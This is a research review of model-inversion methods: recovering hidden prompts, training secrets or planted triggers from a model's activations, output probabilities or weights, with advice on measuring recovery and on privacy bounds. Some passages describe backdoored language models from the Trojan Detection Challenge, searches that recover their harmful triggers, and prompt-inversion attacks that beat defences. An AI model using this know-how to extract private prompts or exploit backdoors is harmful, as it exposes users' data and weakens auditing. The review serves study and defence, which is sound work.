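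False guesses were much harder to remove. The researchers told Claude to make every statement about the text untrue, then compared the resulting autoencoder with a normal one. They used another Claude model to rate the accuracy of the verbalizers' claims.

| Warm-up guesses | FVE after warm-up | Final FVE | Accuracy after warm-up | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
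| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders got almost the same reconstruction score, although hardly anything the second one wrote was true. Reinforcement learning also made the normal one less accurate. The scores were probably close partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when the rest of its guess was false, and the last word is especially useful for reconstructing the activation. When the researchers trained an autoencoder using only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the snippet, it still scored 0.67. False claims may also help if they vary with the subject of the text, because the reconstructor can learn which kinds of falsehood go with which subjects.

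These results come from one fairly small model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. The text supported about 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes, and they trust a claim more when the verbalizer repeats it for several neighbouring tokens. This makes the method better suited to finding the subject of a planted target than to stating the target exactly.

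## Whether a larger inverter recovers more

Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B's, but this doesn't show that size made the difference. Although Opus is probably a far bigger model, the two autoencoders also read different target models and had different training data. Most comparisons between inverters have a similar problem.

The four views predict different results when only the inverter's size increases. If activations keep everything, recovery should be able to reach 100%, although the injectivity theorem provides no estimate of the size required. If recoverability depends on the reader, a larger inverter should help where the smaller one couldn't do the necessary computation and make little difference elsewhere. Recovery could also stall for a long time on a map that is hard to reverse, such as rule 30.

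If inverters supply much of what they seem to recover, a larger one should do better mainly because it contains more knowledge about the world. Much of the improvement would then remain without the activations, and little would appear on random strings. If a designer has limited what the readout contains, recovery error should stop falling at a floor that no inverter can get below.

Usable information can't fall when an observer has a larger set of inverters to choose from. But a larger trained inverter can recover less, because training may not find the best inverter in its class. This may be part of why T5-Base reconstructed text from a single activation better than the much larger Llama 3.

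### Parameters, depth, data and search

An inverter's "size" can mean its number of parameters, its depth, the amount of data it was trained on or the computation it uses on each readout. Parameters and depth usually grow together, but reusing a layer adds depth without adding parameters. The weight reader that applied one layer 16 times was as deep as a 16-layer network but had far fewer parameters, and it still found most of the secrets that the full reader found.

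Searching requires no parameters, as in Słowikowski and Majewski's method. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) describes another search method, which looks for the prompt behind a language model's outputs. Longer prompts were harder to recover, but the difficulty did not grow exponentially with length, so extra computation can help considerably.

A clean test of inverter size would vary the number of parameters and keep the data, search effort and readout fixed. This is difficult with language models because a larger one has usually also learned more from pretraining.

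### Wider decoders for image networks

The cleanest comparison comes from Spiridonov and colleagues, who avoided pretrained decoders altogether. They worked on image classifiers, one convolutional layer at a time. A convolutional layer examines small square patches of its input and turns each patch of d numbers into C numbers, one per filter. The decoder receives the C numbers and has to rebuild the original d. Its score, which they call recoverability, is

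R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the average patch scores 0.

They started with a linear decoder, whose best weights can be calculated exactly. They then added a hidden layer with 1, 4 or 16 times C units. The added part outputs zero before training, so every wider decoder starts as the best linear one. For a layer with d = 1,152 and C = 128, a shape that occurs several times in the classifier ResNet50, the linear decoder has about 149,000 parameters and the widest has about 2.8 million.

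Spiridonov and colleagues ran these decoders on 20 layers from five classifiers. They tested each layer with its trained weights, with random weights, and with weights trained to make reconstruction easy, giving 60 cases. They counted a case as saturated if R² changed by less than 0.01 between 4C and 16C.

The benefit of width depended on how much the layer compressed its input. A patch of 1,152 numbers may vary in only a few hundred directions, so the researchers counted the directions needed to explain 98% of the variance and divided that count by C, the layer's number of outputs. All 21 cases with a ratio below 1, where the layer had at least as many outputs as it needed, were saturated. Only 44% of the 39 cases with a ratio of 1 or more, where the layer had to compress its input, were saturated.

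In the layers that actually compress, recovery kept improving as the decoder got wider, so each score there is a lower bound on what a stronger decoder could recover. The paper plots these gains but doesn't list their values. Even the largest decoder is small, so the experiment can't show where the improvement would end. The results fit the view that recoverability depends on the decoder, since extra capacity helped mainly where the linear decoder had left something unrecovered.

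One of the paper's checks is a reason to be cautious about small gains. The researchers shuffled the targets, so the readouts were unrelated to the patches the decoder had to produce. A decoder should then score about zero on new patches, but the average was 0.107 at 4 times C and 0.124 at 16 times C. That increase is larger than the 0.01 change they used to decide whether a decoder was still improving.

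A small decoder may still be good enough for comparing two readouts. Spiridonov and colleagues asked whether trained or random weights preserve more of a layer's input, and the answer was the same with the linear decoder as with the widest one in 18 of 20 layers. Switching between these decoders typically changed the difference between trained and random weights by 0.010, and never by more than 0.061.

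Two decoders can also agree and both be wrong. In a separate test, the researchers used 3 × 3 patches of black and white pixels, which have only 512 possible values, so they could calculate exactly how much information each encoder kept. They compared encoders trained on a labelling task with random ones. The linear decoder identified the encoder that kept more information in 68% of pairs, and a decoder with a hidden layer did so in 77%. The best possible decoder reached only 90%, because R², unlike information, gives more weight to the directions in which patches vary most.

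### Text decoders of different sizes

The nearest equivalent for text is in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which describes a verbalizer that can read other models' activations. An adapter (a small trained network) turns a single activation into a series of vectors that the decoder, a language model, reads as if they were words. The decoder then answers a question about the original passage, which is at most 64 tokens long. The researchers tested four Qwen3 models as the decoder, all on the same activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

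| Decoder's parameters | Loss on the right answers (nats per token) | Word overlap with the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.917 | 0.250 |
| 4 billion | 1.639 | 0.284 |
| 8 billion | 1.563 | 0.294 |
| 14 billion | 1.505 | 0.309 |

The loss fell with every increase in size. The smallest decoder typically gave the right token a probability of about 15%, and the largest about 22%. The improvement slowed a little but didn't stop. Each doubling lowered the loss by about 0.10 nats between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and by 0.07 to 0.08 after that. In a related setup, five training runs with different random seeds varied by only about 0.001 nats, so these differences are unlikely to be luck. (The paper's text states that the 8-billion-parameter decoder gave worse answers than the 4-billion one on every measure, but its own figures show this for only one measure out of four.)

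It is less clear that the larger decoders recovered more information from the activation. They are also better at predicting how an answer is likely to be worded, which lowers the loss whether or not they use the activation. The paper has a good control for this, a fine-tuned decoder that answers without activations. Fine-tuning alone helped a lot with questions about things like tone or topic, but the decoder was still weak on specific facts from the passage. The comparison of sizes doesn't include this control. Running it at all four sizes would show how much of the improvement came from the activation.

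Adding parameters to the adapter did not help in the same way. Enlarging one type of adapter from about 100 million to just over a billion parameters, by having it produce more vectors, raised the loss from 1.683 to 1.741. Making another type four layers deep instead of one had almost no effect. The best design had a medium-sized adapter of 241 million parameters and four times as many trainable weights inside the decoder as the other designs of its type. More training questions also improved the answers. Whether a larger inverter does better therefore depends on where the extra parameters go.

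In an earlier experiment, reported in *Rep2Text* (2025), Zhao, He and colleagues found almost no benefit from a larger decoder. Their inverter tries to reconstruct a whole text from its last token's activation. With activations from Mistral 7B and 16-token texts, it recovered about half of the words, scoring 0.52 with both Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B as the decoder. With activations from Llama 3.2 3B, both decoders scored 0.46.

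The two results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues trained only the adapter and left the decoder unchanged, so the larger model could not learn to read activations. Their decoders also differed in size by a factor of less than three, compared with 23 in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. When they also trained the decoder, the reconstructions improved slightly, but they added 960,000 training texts at the same time, which may explain the gain.

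The length of the text mattered much more than the size of the decoder. The word-overlap score fell from about 0.6 for 8 tokens to 0.3 for 64, while measures of whether the inverter found the right topic fell by less than 20%. For example, the inverter turned "List of shipwrecks in September 1842" into a list of shipwrecks in January 1840. The activation is large enough to hold the missing details. Llama 3.1 8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and 64 tokens from its vocabulary need at most about 1,090 bits. So either the target model doesn't keep the details in a form that the inverter can read, or the inverter hasn't learned to read them.

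Other claims about size are more confounded. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced latent interpretation tuning and reported that it "scales well with increasing dataset and model size". But the decoder reads activations from its own base model, so a larger decoder also means a larger target model. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same method on more diverse tasks, which tests the effect of data, not size. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) found that an inverter based on T5 did clearly better than one based on BERT, and attributed this mainly to T5's more extensive pretraining. But T5 also has a different architecture and was trained to generate text.

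### Giving the same inverter more to read

An observer with a weak inverter may gain more from a larger readout than from a larger inverter. The clearest evidence comes from attacks that use next-token probabilities, which some companies let customers see. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Base to recover a hidden prompt from the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. T5-Base recovered 27% of test prompts exactly.

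Morris and colleagues report that larger inverters recovered more, but they tested none beyond hundreds of millions of parameters. The size of the target model made very little difference. When they attacked GPT-2 models of several sizes, reconstruction quality varied by no more than one BLEU point.

Facts that an inverter learned in its own training can make its wrong answers more convincing. One prompt mentioned that John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* came out in 1937. The inverter changed the book to J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the date to 1951, the year Salinger's novel came out. That year must have come from T5's own training. A larger inverter would have learned more facts of this kind, so its errors might be harder to spot.

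Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, kept the inverter at about the same size and gave it more to read. They used the probabilities from many steps of the target model's reply, not just the first. To make this affordable, they relied on the way a language model calculates probabilities. If h is the final activation and wₜ is the list of output weights for token t, then

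log pₜ = wₜ · h − c

where c is the same for every token. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's removes c and leaves a weighted sum of the numbers in h. With enough of these differences, an observer can work out h up to a linear transformation. For Llama 2 7B, this takes about 4,100 probabilities per step instead of 32,000. It also means that someone who can see these probabilities has nearly the same readout as someone who can see the last token's activation at the final layer.

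The table shows the results for Llama 2 Chat.

| Steps per prompt in training | Steps per prompt in testing | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3% |
| 16 | 16 | 40.5% |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4% |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0% |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1% |

Exact recovery more than doubled without a larger inverter. An inverter trained on 16 steps improved when given 32, so part of the gain required no further training. Nazir and colleagues suggest that extra steps help because models often repeat or paraphrase the prompt in their replies, and some parts of it appear only later. The benefit shrinks as the readout grows. *GPT, But Backwards* found the same pattern with search, where extra output tokens and scores helped less and less.

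Comparing inverters from different papers is therefore risky. If one inverter is larger and also receives more positions, layers or steps of output, the larger readout could explain the whole difference in recovery, as it probably does for Bell's two inverters for GPT-2 small.

### How much text one vector can hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, showed that a decoder can unpack a long text from a single vector, so a general limit on decoders wouldn't explain an inverter's failure on long texts. They froze the weights of an ordinary language model and placed one adjustable vector in front of a text. They then changed the vector little by little until the model could predict the text from it, repeating this separately for each text.

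A text counted as packed if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly. The model predicted each token from the correct earlier tokens, so one mistake couldn't cause errors in later predictions. The table gives the longest texts for which each model met this threshold.

| Model | Tokens of book text | Tokens of random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia 410M | 96 | 72 |
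| Pythia 1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 792 |

The columns differ because the model can predict book text more easily than random words, so the vector has to supply less information for each token. For Llama 3.1 8B, Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much the vector lowered the model's total loss over a text. The reduction was only about 7% smaller for random words than for book text, so the vector held a similar amount of information in both cases. The model's knowledge of language accounted for most of the extra tokens recovered from book text.

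The third view can't explain all of the improvement with size, because larger models also packed more random words. Vector width also increases with model size, from 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B to 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Doubling the width could account for doubling the text, but book tokens tripled and random-word tokens rose by a factor of 2.5. Pretraining matters as well. Models with around a billion parameters ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, and the older Pythia 2.8B reached only 128.

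Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. This agrees with the results for next-token probabilities, where a fixed inverter did better with a larger readout.

These figures are not estimates of how much text an attacker could recover from a real activation, because Kuratov and colleagues could choose whichever vector suited the decoder best. An attacker has to use the vector the target model produced, and training shaped that vector to predict the next token, not to store the text. A decoder with 8 billion parameters can write out 1,568 tokens from a suitable vector, but *Rep2Text*'s decoder of the same size recovered only about half the words of a 16-token text from an ordinary one. The main difficulty therefore seems to be interpreting the format in which the target model stores the text, and a larger inverter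 will help only if it learns to do that.

### Estimating a floor

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size, data or computing power. Researchers have fitted such laws to language model training, and one for inverters could show whether recovery approaches 100% or levels off below it. None of these studies provides one. Kuratov and colleagues write that finding the exact laws for vector capacity needs further analysis, and Nazir and colleagues list a larger inverter as future work.

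An invented example shows why a few results can't settle the question. Suppose a researcher trains three inverters on the same data and measures the fraction of the text that each one fails to recover. The fraction is 0.50 for the inverter with 10 million parameters, 0.30 for the one with 100 million and 0.22 for the one with 1 billion.

The first tenfold increase removes 0.20 of the text and the second removes 0.08, which is 0.4 times as much. If every further increase removes 0.4 times as much as the one before, the remaining gains are 0.032, 0.0128 and so on, which add up to about 0.053. The unrecovered fraction would then never fall below 0.22 − 0.053 ≈ 0.167. As a formula, this is

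u = 0.167 + 0.333 × 0.4ᵏ

where u is the unrecovered fraction and k is the number of tenfold increases above 10 million parameters.

The formula fits all three results perfectly, but that is no evidence for it. It has three adjustable numbers, so it can be made to fit almost any three results that improve at a slowing rate. Another formula with three adjustable numbers fits just as well and has no floor:

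u = 0.552 / (k + 1.13)^0.806

| Parameters | Measured | With a floor of 0.167 | With no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 million | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 billion | not measured | 0.188 | 0.176 |
| 100 billion | not measured | 0.175 | 0.148 |

According to the second formula, a large enough inverter would recover everything, but it would have to be extremely large. The two formulas' predictions for an inverter with 10 billion parameters differ by only 0.012, so even training a fourth, much more expensive inverter might not show which formula is right.

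Small measurement errors make the estimate less reliable. If each of the three results is off by up to 0.01, the first formula's floor could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.21.

The same uncertainty applies to the four decoders in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. A curve with a floor of 1.0 nats fits their losses to within 0.002 nats, and a power law with no floor fits them to within 0.012 nats. The first fit is closer, but it has an extra adjustable parameter, and differences in the four models' pretraining could easily account for the rest of the difference. A floor in that experiment would also be hard to interpret, because a question can have many correct answers and no decoder could always predict the exact wording in the test set.

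Even a well-established floor might come from limited training data rather than from the readout. If all the inverters learned from the same 100,000 examples, recovery could level off because that was too few, and a larger training set would then lower the floor without any change to the activations.

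## How to measure recovery so that the answer means something

If an inverter recovers 40% of hidden texts, the readout may hold too little information to recover the rest, or the inverter may need more training. Many of the recovered texts might also have been guessable without the readout. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that reconstruct training images, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of these attacks and no agreed way to score them, so published recovery rates are hard to compare.

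### A procedure

1. Define the hidden thing and its prior, which is the probability of each possible answer before anyone sees the readout. The prior determines how well guessing would do. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the example of a training photograph of a car. If the attacker wants only the four digits on its number plate, there are 10,000 possibilities, or 13.3 bits to recover. A score based on all the pixels would mostly measure the background.

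2. For a training target, confirm that the model learned it. Otherwise an inverter may fail because there is nothing to find. One measure that Wen and colleagues describe compares models trained with and without a particular example. If 95% of the models that saw the example classify it correctly and 30% of the others do, its memorisation score is 0.65. If the figures are 95% and 94%, the models hardly needed to memorise it.

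3. Hold out whole models as well as inputs. A reader trained and tested on the same "moon" model could score 100% by always answering "moon". The test models also need secrets that no training model had. Balle and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 1,000 test images and kept all of those images out of the weight reader's training.

4. Train readers of several sizes until their loss on new examples stops falling, and put the same effort into tuning each one. Small choices can matter more than size. SODA, the search method in *GPT, But Backwards*, recovered 79.5% of hidden inputs in its full form. Without one component, which shrinks the search's working values slightly at every step, it recovered 20.0%.

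5. Compare the readers with a search that uses as much computation in total, including the cost of training the readers and any example models. From the readout that gave SODA 79.5%, a trained inverter recovered only 3.9%, so a researcher who tried only the inverter would have badly underestimated the readout. Those inputs were random tokens, which learned inverters find difficult. When the inverter had only the model's output text, it recovered 0.5% of random inputs, but a version trained on children's stories recovered 29.4% of new ones.

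6. Measure the property and exact recovery on the same readout and the same test cases. If a probe succeeds at one layer and an inverter fails at another, the difference may come from the layers.

### What each score misses

An invented example shows how far apart the scores can be. Every hidden message has the form "Please book a dentist appointment for customer 47", with ten equally likely kinds of appointment and 100 equally likely customer numbers, so there are 1,000 possible messages. A reader can identify the kind of appointment from the readout 95% of the time, but the readout contains nothing about the customer. The reader's best guess at the whole message is right about 1% of the time (0.95 × 1/100). The table treats each word or number as one token.

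| Score | With the readout | Best guess without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of appointment (the property) | 95% | 10% |
| Exact match | 1% | 0.1% |
| Token accuracy | 87% | 76% |
| Right message in the top 100 guesses | 95% | 10% |
| Bits saved over the prior | 2.9 of 10.0 | 0 |

Exact match is the share of hidden inputs or targets that the inverter reproduces in full. It counts one wrong digit as a complete failure, so it can miss a serious leak. In *GPT, But Backwards*, SODA recovered none of the longer messages containing invented personal data in full, but it put 139 private tokens in the right places, including nine from passwords. These were under 1% of all the private tokens.

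Token accuracy is the share of tokens the reader gets right, and predictable words can make it very high. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) therefore reports sensitive tokens, such as medical terms, separately from common ones. An attacker who recovers "What information do we have for" but not the patient's name or illness has learned little. Scores for similarity in meaning also need a baseline. One search in *GPT, But Backwards* got no tokens right, yet its guesses averaged 61.5% similarity to the originals.

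Top-k recovery counts a success if the right answer is among the inverter's k best guesses. It suits an observer who can easily check guesses, for example by running each one through the target model. It doesn't measure how much work the checking takes, and a large k makes chance successes common.

R² suits numerical targets such as pixels, because it measures how much of their variance the reader reproduces. But it can be high even when the reader misses a low-variance but important part of the target. If the target is two independent numbers with variances of 99 and 1, a reader that recovers only the first scores 0.99, even if the second is the secret.

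The bits saved over the prior (the drop in log-loss when the reader sees the readout) estimate usable information and include partial recovery. In the appointment example, the saving of 2.9 bits out of 10.0 shows that most of the message is still unknown. But the average doesn't identify which part leaked, and a few confident mistakes can hide real recovery, since giving the right answer a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits of log-loss for that example. Many search methods don't produce probabilities, so a researcher has to add a rule for assigning probabilities before scoring those methods this way.

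### Controls

A researcher can measure how much of a reader's score comes from guessing by training a second reader with the same design and training examples, but with zeros in place of the readout. Without this control, the researcher may mistake the reader's knowledge of the language for recovery. *SpliTEE* (2026), which tests a system for protecting prompts, reports that 12.7% of the tokens an attacker produced from noisy activations were in the original prompt, but cautions that this may not be meaningful because unrelated prompts also share tokens.

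When a researcher claims that activations reveal a training target or something the model has inferred, the right comparison is a reader that sees only the input text. This control guards against crediting the activations with facts that anyone could get from the text. If the reader being tested receives both text and activations, the control provides the baseline for conditional probing. It makes no sense when the text itself is what the reader is trying to recover.

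Researchers use a shuffled-target control to check whether a score above zero could arise without recovery. They pair each readout with the answer from a different case and repeat the whole experiment, including the tuning. The reader should then do no better than the prior. If it does better, the original score may also be too high, perhaps because the researchers chose the best of many readers using the test data.

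*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probing and other methods can produce equally plausible findings from randomly initialised target models, which have their starting weights but no training. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses still found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. If a probe does as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, its success isn't evidence that training taught the model the property.

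If an inverter can also recover text from an untrained network, that doesn't weaken a privacy attack, because the text has still been recovered. For a training target, a more informative control is a model trained the same way on a different target. The inverter should no longer give the original answer when it is applied to that model.

When a designer has protected the readout, the researcher also needs an adaptive attacker, meaning a reader trained against the finished defence. Otherwise, the researcher may conclude that information is gone when it is only hidden from one reader. Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested a defence that adds a learned change to each activation and is trained jointly with a reader it tries to defeat. That reader ended up recovering only about 50% of tokens, but a new reader trained on the finished defence recovered more than 85%. Noorbakhsh and colleagues also prove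 that such a change can't reduce mutual information if different activations stay different after it.

An adaptive attacker doesn't always do much better. In *SpliTEE*, knowing how the noise worked helped only slightly. *SpliTEE* also used a capable language model to repair the recovered text. This raised the share of correct tokens from 72% to 89% when there was no noise, but made no meaningful difference to text recovered from heavily noised activations. That makes it less likely that the first attacker had just failed to combine the available clues.

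### The original or something that acts like it

Suppose a user accuses a chatbot of writing "Your face is ugly" but doesn't publish the prompt. The company wants to find the prompt or show that none exists. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Slander?*, distinguish two goals for this search. Exact inversion means recovering the original prompt x. Weak inversion means finding any prompt x′ that makes the output y at least as likely:

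P(y|x′) ≥ P(y|x)

The search found a jumble of words and symbols that gave GPT-2 a 39% chance of producing the insult above, compared with almost zero from a plain request for an insult.

On 30 prompts from chatbot conversations, the best search achieved weak inversion 99% of the time and exact inversion 0% of the time. It started from a copy of the output, which was already enough for weak inversion 86% of the time, and the text it added seemed to make the model repeat that copy. Running searches for 40 hours didn't recover any of the original prompts.

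The same problem arose with planted triggers in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. As Maloyan, Verma and colleagues describe in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the organisers fine-tuned a language model to give 100 harmful outputs in response to 1,000 secret triggers, ten for each output. Entrants received the model, all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

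The competition scored entrants' triggers on whether they produced the harmful outputs and on recall, their word overlap with the planted triggers. Entrants could score high on producing the outputs, but the best recall was about 0.16. Sampling sentences similar to the known triggers achieved about the same recall. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a recall of 0.14 for random guessing, because unrelated phrases overlap by chance, and about 0.17 for the best methods. It suggests that the gap between the output score and recall grows with model size, but does not test this.

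SODA later did much better at exact recovery by using more information about the output. In the main test in *GPT, But Backwards*, the hidden inputs were random sequences of one to ten tokens, given to a model with 33 million parameters. SODA used the model's scores for every possible next token and recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly, compared with 19.7% for the best earlier method. It recovered nearly all inputs of up to five tokens but only 13.6% of those with ten. With 25 tokens of output text and no scores, its overall success rate fell to 3.6%.

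Many inputs can produce the same short text, but far fewer produce the same token scores. In tests with inputs of up to three tokens, 98% of the inputs SODA accepted were wrong when it had to match only one token of output text. With 25 tokens, 15% were wrong. None were wrong when it also had the scores of the two most likely tokens at each step. Finding an input that produces the same output as the original is therefore good evidence of exact recovery only if the comparison covers enough of the model's behaviour.

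SODA also recovered six of the challenge's planted triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 steps. But it used the scores the model produced in response to each trigger, which the 2023 entrants didn't have and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger normally wouldn't have.

Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what the observer wants. It is useless to someone trying to read a private message, but it can prove to an auditor that a model can produce a harmful output. It doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger, because a strong search might force the same output from an ordinary model. Running the search on a model with no planted triggers would test this.

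Image attacks have a similar weakness. Some adjust a picture until a classifier labels it as a certain person with high confidence. Wen and colleagues note that critics think this recovers only a typical example of the class, not a photograph from the training set.

### What a failed inverter proves

If an inverter passes the controls and recovers 40% of hidden texts, at least 40% are recoverable from that readout. This is a lower bound, because a better inverter might recover more. If an inverter recovers nothing, the lower bound is zero, which is no evidence of safety unless there is reason to think other inverters would also fail.

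Attackers can sometimes reconstruct images without knowing the network's random starting weights. Balle and colleagues' attack failed when the attacker didn't know them. Using five million shadow networks, 500 for each of 10,000 images, didn't improve the reconstructions, and they suggested that reconstruction might not be possible in this case. Maciazek and Allison later succeeded without the starting weights, although they attacked small retrained layers and much smaller training sets.

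A failed search is more informative if the researcher knows how often the search normally succeeds. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps. *GPT, But Backwards* concludes that if SODA finds nothing in that time, one can be 90% confident that the input doesn't have four tokens. That is roughly right if the chance of a four-token input was 50% beforehand, since the failure reduces it to 9%, but a 90% chance would fall only to 47%. The conclusion also assumes that the hidden input is no harder to find than the random inputs in the test.

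### Arguments that cover every inverter

An upper bound on recovery needs an argument that applies to every possible inverter, or at least to every inverter with realistic computing power. The simplest such argument is to count the readout's possible values, but this helps only when the readout is very small.

Mutual information gives another bound. Noorbakhsh and colleagues use a result called Fano's inequality. If there are N equally likely prompts and the readout has I bits of mutual information with the prompt, then

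chance of exact recovery ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ N

For prompts of 300 bits and a readout with 29 bits of information, the limit is 10%, because mutual information is an average and the readout might reveal the whole prompt about one time in ten and nothing the rest of the time. The formula can fail if some prompts are much more likely than others. If everyone sends the same prompt, for example, an attacker can always guess it, even though the readout contains no information about it.

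The value of I is also hard to find. Noorbakhsh and colleagues estimate it with a trained reader, but a reader's loss gives only a lower bound on mutual information, so a guarantee based on it could be false. Counting the bits a layer can hold doesn't help their defence much either. The narrowest layer they tried has 256 numbers per token, or 4,096 bits at 16 bits each, while identifying a token from Llama 2's vocabulary takes at most 15 bits.

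### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a proved guarantee that doesn't rely on a trained reader. A randomised training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set E of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E)

When ε is small, no single example can change the outcome much. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each example's effect on each weight update and then adding noise.

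Balle and colleagues use the definition to bound the probability that reconstruction succeeds. Let κ be the probability that the best guess made without the model succeeds. Then no attack on the model can succeed with probability above κ × e^ε. To see why, suppose training had used a substitute for the secret example. The model would contain nothing about the secret, so an attack would succeed with probability at most κ. Putting the secret example back makes any outcome at most e^ε times more likely, including a successful attack.

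Suppose e^ε is 8, so ε is about 2.1. If the secret is one of 1,000 equally likely strings, an attacker can recover it at most 0.8% of the time. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, the formula gives 8 × 50% = 400%, which is no limit at all. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove a more general bound, which in this case becomes

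chance of success ≤ the smaller of κe^ε and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ)

For the yes-or-no property, this gives a limit of about 94%. The same guarantee can therefore rule out nearly all exact recovery but barely protect a property.

Kulynych and colleagues recommend also reporting advantage, the attacker's success rate minus the baseline. For state-level data from the 2020 US Census, where ε was 10.6, a standard analysis allowed an advantage of over 99 percentage points, but their bound lowers the worst case to 52. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the limit is below 0.001 points.

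Hayes and colleagues measured how close a real attack can come to such a limit. Their attacker had to pick the missing training image from ten candidates, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. At ε = 4, κ × e^ε is about 5.5, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. They proved tighter limits by analysing the training procedure directly. When each update used 1% of the examples, the limit was about 20% and their attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each update used 99%, the limit was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. The best possible attack's success rate must lie between the two figures in each case, and this range is much more informative than one attack's success rate alone. Because ε was the same in both cases, the results also show that ε doesn't fully determine the risk of reconstruction.

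The limits also apply to an attacker who sees only the finished weights, because Hayes and colleagues' attacker saw every noisy update made during training. The protection reduces accuracy somewhat. In a separate test, an image classifier trained with ε = 10 was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 93.9% for the best one trained without privacy.

A very large ε guarantees practically nothing, since at ε = 5,000, e^ε has 2,172 digits. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) applied differential privacy to a language model's activations and found that inversion worked equally well at that level.

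The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. A Taboo model learns its secret word from many conversations, so protecting each conversation separately may not hide the word. If the word appears in k conversations, the factor e^ε can grow to e^(kε). To protect the word, the developer would have to treat all the conversations about it as one example.

### Cryptographic limits

If someone encrypts the activations with a key the observer doesn't have, no practical inverter can recover any information about their contents without breaking the cipher. As with one-way functions, this guarantee rests on unproved assumptions.

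A cryptographic hash is a closer match for a readout that shows only a property. A hash turns a secret into a short code that anyone can use to check a guess, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the secret. This protects the secret only if it is hard to guess. An attacker can find a four-digit PIN from its hash by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

A function can be hard to invert and still reveal a lot about its input. If a readout contains the first half of a long random string and a hash of the second half, recovering the whole string is impractical, but anyone can read the first half. A guarantee against exact recovery therefore doesn't protect properties of the input unless the proof covers them too.
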